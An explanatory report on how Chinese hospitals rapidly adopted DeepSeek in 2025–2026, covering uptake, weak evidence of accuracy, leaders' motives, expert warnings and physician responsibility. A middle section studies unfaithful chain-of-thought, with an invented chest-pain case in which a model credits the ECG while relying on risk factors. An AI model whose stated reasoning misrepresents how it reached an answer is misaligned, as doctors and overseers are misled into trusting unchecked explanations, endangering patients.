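Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and social media accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals up to late June 2025 and found 58 DeepSeek systems in 48 hospitals. The first system dates from February 10, three weeks after R1's release, and a month later there were 37 systems. Many lower-ranked hospitals also adopted DeepSeek. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025) reports that at least 300 hospitals were using it by early March, but gives no source for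 the figure.

Hospitals used DeepSeek for clinical work as well as paperwork. Of the 58 systems, 35 were meant to help with diagnosis, 29 with clinical notes, 28 with appointments and 23 with recommending treatment. At least 37 ran on private servers, and the hospitals did not disclose how the rest were hosted.

Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, studied the 20 highest-ranked hospitals and ten others of various grades. All 24 hospitals whose hosting arrangements they could establish ran their models on site. Most of the top hospitals that named a version used the full R1, but eight of the ten others used only smaller versions with 32 or 70 billion parameters. The smaller versions are separate models trained to imitate R1's output, including the way it writes out its reasoning.

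Few hospitals published evidence that their systems worked. Jiang and colleagues compared the 58 announcements with 27 published studies of DeepSeek. They found that 21 of the announcements mentioned an assessment before launch and only 13 gave any results. None described the test cases or the method.

| | Hospital announcements (58) | Published studies (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in diagnosis | 90% to 100% | 62% to 89%, against a known answer |
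| Accuracy in recommending treatment | 85% to 95% | 64% to 87%, as judged by experts |
| Mentioned the risk of inappropriate recommendations | 1 | 13 |

The hospitals may have had easier cases or better-adapted systems, and some may have run tests that they never published. But the studies aren't good evidence that the hospitals' systems work well, because none tested a system that a hospital had installed and half used 21 cases or fewer.

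### How much clinicians used it

A hospital's announcement that it has adopted DeepSeek shows only that it obtained the model and probably switched it on. *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 571 medical professionals and found that 43 percent worked somewhere that had installed DeepSeek. The share was 48 percent in eastern China and 23 percent in the west. Only 121 of the 571 had ever used DeepSeek to help write clinical notes, one of the tasks for which hospitals most often installed it. About 247 respondents had it at work, so at least half of those with access had not tried it for notes. The survey did not measure use for diagnosis in the same way. *Adoption, usage patterns, and perceptions of DeepSeek among medical interns* found that about a third of interns at one teaching hospital used DeepSeek.

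Critical care doctors appear much keener. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The “DeepSeek effect” and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence*, surveyed 456 of them in December 2024 and 372 in December 2025, all at large hospitals and with teaching duties. The share using generative AI rose from 65 to 94 percent. The size of that rise is doubtful, because only 26 percent of the second group recalled using such tools before January 2025, and that figure should have been near 65 if the two groups were alike. Only about a third of the users in the second group relied mainly on DeepSeek or related models, and most of the others used different Chinese models. The survey counted any use, including doctors' private use of chatbots, so it provides little evidence about the systems that hospitals had installed.

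### Why hospital leaders moved so fast

The best evidence on the leaders' motives comes from Zhi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Perceptions and Attitudes to Adopting Generative AI in Professional Settings*. They interviewed 32 directors, deputy directors and department heads at three large hospitals in August 2024 and again in February 2025, the month of the first DeepSeek installations. In the first round, everyone favoured generative AI in principle, but many senior leaders wanted staff to experiment at no cost to the hospital. One said there was no budget for it and could not see how investing in it would help a leader's career. By the second round, several were planning projects with budgets, and the number who could correctly describe generative AI had risen from 17 to 29.

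Imitation has the most direct support. A senior leader said other hospitals were already using AI and added, "We will fall behind if we don't do anything." In February 2025, those hospitals had very little experience for others to learn from. The oldest installations were a few weeks old, and the first study of DeepSeek's performance in health care came out on the last day of the month. Jiang and colleagues also think social media made hospitals afraid of appearing backward. Doctors in Zhou's survey gave the influence of colleagues and professional media a weight of only 4 percent among their reasons for using AI more, but they were describing their own habits, and people seldom like to say they followed the crowd.

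The effect of national policy is harder to assess. In November 2024 the National Health Commission published a reference guide listing 84 uses of AI in health care, including reading scans and supporting decisions about particular diseases. Zhi and colleagues infer that official endorsement pushed leaders to act. None of the leaders they quote mentions an instruction from the government, and the doctors ranked institutional policy last. But the guide came out between the two rounds of interviews, so it could have made a proposal easier to defend. It does not explain why hospitals rushed to adopt DeepSeek in February 2025, within weeks of R1's release. A stronger national push came in November 2025, when five authorities called for hospitals in the top two of China's three tiers to adopt AI widely by 2030, as Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025)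 reports. By then, many of the leading hospitals had been running DeepSeek for nine months.

DeepSeek's low cost and the option to host it on site made the rush possible. Lv and colleagues estimate that the 32-billion-parameter version costs 100,000 to 300,000 yuan a year to run (roughly $14,000 to $42,000), and the full model at least 2 million. Hosting a model on site also avoids sending patient records to an outside company, which privacy rules make difficult. However, other Chinese models with open weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen, had offered both advantages since 2023 without starting a comparable rush. DeepSeek also performed better, which the doctors ranked as their main reason, and it was famous. Its fame seems to have made it easier to get money. One leader, who had needed a specific project before applying for money, said it was "Much easier now, especially with DeepSeek", because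 everybody was promoting it.

The visible reasoning appealed to some of DeepSeek's advocates. Lv and colleagues claim that it makes the model more interpretable and helps staff to trust it, although two of them work for a company that builds such systems with hospitals. *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap* (Chang, Xu and Wei, 2025), by three neurosurgeons at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, lists interpretability, privacy and cost as the main obstacles to using language models in hospitals, and presents DeepSeek as progress on all three. But no leader quoted by Zhi and colleagues mentions wanting to see a model's reasons. The researchers asked about resources, staff readiness and usefulness, and leaders might have mentioned visible reasoning if asked about it directly. On the available evidence, it was at most a minor cause of adoption.

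### Why written reasoning may not be the real reason

A language model writes text piece by piece, basing each piece on everything before it. Its written reasoning can therefore influence its answer, unlike a heatmap made afterwards. But the model also draws directly on the original question, and the reasoning may leave out the detail in the question that decided the answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer and plausible if it would convince a reader, and a doctor can judge only whether it is plausible.

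Take an invented case. A 64-year-old smoker with diabetes has chest pain, and his electrocardiogram (ECG) has the pattern of a blocked artery. The model writes that the ECG is the decisive finding and concludes that he is having a heart attack, to which it gives a probability of 92 percent. A cardiologist would probably approve. To check whether the ECG really was decisive, a researcher can delete one finding at a time from the case and run the model again:

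$$\text{effect of a finding} = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{whole case}) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{case without the finding})$$

Suppose that the results are:

- without the ECG: 92 − 90 = 2 points
- without the smoking and diabetes: 92 − 47 = 45 points

The model based its answer mostly on the patient's risk factors, although it gave the ECG as the reason. The diagnosis was right, so nobody has a reason to question the explanation. The next patient is also a diabetic smoker with chest pain, but his ECG shows an inflamed heart lining. The model may well diagnose a heart attack again and write an equally fluent paragraph about the ECG. Some treatments for a heart attack, such as clot-dissolving drugs, could then cause dangerous bleeding around his heart.

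*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) gives a similar example of a student who gets the diagnosis right but misses a subtle ECG finding. The study tested several models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and found that their stated reasoning was often less faithful when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. A hospital that tests only accuracy could therefore approve a model whose stated reasoning is misleading. However, exam questions are tidier than patient records, and the models may have been trained on similar ones, which would make it easier for them to answer without relying on the stated reasoning.

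*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, describes a clinical test that deleted steps from the written reasoning instead of facts from the case. Only about 10 percent of the steps made a difference when deleted individually. That figure may understate how much the steps matter, since reasoning that makes the same point twice can lose either sentence without effect. Repetition does not as easily explain why removing a step improved the prediction about as often as it worsened it, which one would not expect if the steps supported the prediction. The review also cites experiments from 2023 in which researchers steered models' answers with irrelevant cues that the models never mentioned in their explanations.

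Researchers still disagree about how far to generalize. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the strong position in its title, but it cites one paper arguing that reasoning can be faithful even when it leaves out such a cue, and another arguing that the measured rate of faithfulness depends on the method used. A hospital can't assume R1's reasoning is true just because it reads well, though none of this work establishes that the reasoning is usually false.

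More capable models might depend even less on the reasoning they write out. If a model can reach its diagnosis without that text, the text is weaker evidence of how it got there, so a hospital that replaces R1 with a newer model would have to test the new model's reasoning again. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, draws on interviews with 25 experts to examine how well current ways of overseeing AI would work as models improve.

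An unfaithful argument can still be useful, because a doctor can check that the ECG has the pattern described and that the pattern means what the text claims, whether or not the argument influenced the model. Duke's nurses also gave physicians reasons unrelated to how the sepsis model worked. The danger is that a doctor accepts the argument without checking it, and step-by-step reasoning did not measurably help the American radiologists reject wrong advice.

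### The warnings and the replies

In April 2025, researchers in China, including Wong Tien Yin, the founding head of Tsinghua University's medical schools, warned in *JAMA* that hospitals were adopting DeepSeek too quickly. According to The Star, they said that the model tends to produce "plausible but factually incorrect outputs", and that some doctors might rely on these too much while more careful doctors would lose time checking them in urgent cases. They also warned that on-site hosting, which hospitals chose for privacy, makes each hospital responsible for its own security, and that many lack the means to manage it. Other specialists told The Wire China that they feared a chaotic rollout.

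The neurosurgeons at Peking Union disagree and see on-site hosting as a way to avoid the privacy problem. Both sides may be right, since a large hospital with its own security staff gains more from keeping its data on site than a county hospital does. Lv and colleagues support DeepSeek but call the wave of installations "a bold and risky endeavor" and suggest that lower-level hospitals might do better to wait for mature medical products.

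Specialists at nearly 30 Chinese institutions gave a more practical reply in *Expert consensus on the deployment of DeepSeek in medical institutions* (Cao, Wang et al., 2025). They advise hospitals to check whether the model fits a clinical need before installing it, and afterwards to monitor its performance and plan for emergencies. The advice is sound, but 33 of the 100 top-ranked hospitals had already installed DeepSeek by March 10, before the paper appeared.

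### Who signs the decision

Chinese rules give the final decision to a doctor. A national standard from 2017 required doctors who used AI-assisted diagnosis software to have at least five years' experience in the field and to complete approved training. It covered software that had proved effective in clinical trials, but a general language model installed within weeks had no such evidence behind it. *Innovation in artificial intelligence medical regulatory and governance* (Chen and Wang, 2024) explains that regulators in most countries treat medical AI as an assistant, so a physician signs the result and bears the legal responsibility. In August 2026, new Chinese ethics guidelines for research on imaging AI repeated that an AI output is not a final diagnosis, according to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026).

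Jiang and colleagues point out that China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly bind the companies that provide it and place few duties on a hospital that installs it. Only one of the 48 hospitals mentioned requiring physicians to take final responsibility. Others may have had this requirement without announcing it, since physicians would be expected to take responsibility under the law anyway.

A doctor's signature protects patients only if the doctor is prepared to disagree with the model. In Zhou's survey, 42 percent of critical care doctors said in December 2025 that they would trust generative AI when it contradicted their own judgement, down from 50 percent a year earlier. Over the same period, the share who would trust it when they had not yet formed a judgement rose from 57 to 65 percent. Only about 14 percent had received any training in its use.

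### Measured results and withdrawals

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, reviewed 353 studies published up to November 2025. They rated two thirds as low-quality evidence and found no randomized trials that measured patient outcomes.

In one of the more direct tests, seven junior doctors of traditional Chinese medicine diagnosed a set of cases, then diagnosed them again with DeepSeek's suggestions. Five senior specialists scored the reports without knowing who had written them. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) found that all seven doctors improved (p = 0.016). This is the lowest p-value the test can give for seven people (2/2⁷), so it adds nothing to the fact that they all improved. The study had no group that diagnosed the cases twice without DeepSeek, so some of the improvement may have come from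 seeing the cases a second time.

Hospitals' own figures are more impressive and harder to check. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a journal comment, credits DeepSeek's systems with a 40-fold gain in the efficiency of patient follow-up. In China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026), West China Hospital in Chengdu reports that its AI wrote more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025 and saved doctors over 300,000 hours, or about 16 minutes per record. That is believable for a long admission note, but the article does not explain how the hospital measured the time saved. The hospital's system combines more than ten general models with over 50 specialized ones, so it is unclear how much of the saving, if any, came from DeepSeek.

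There appear to be no public reports of a hospital withdrawing DeepSeek. This is weak evidence that they have all kept it, because hospitals announce new technology far more readily than its withdrawal. Some may have switched to other models. China Daily reports that a growing number of hospitals are developing their own, including Med-Go, whose development was led by doctors at Shanghai's East Hospital and which more than 30 other major hospitals now use.
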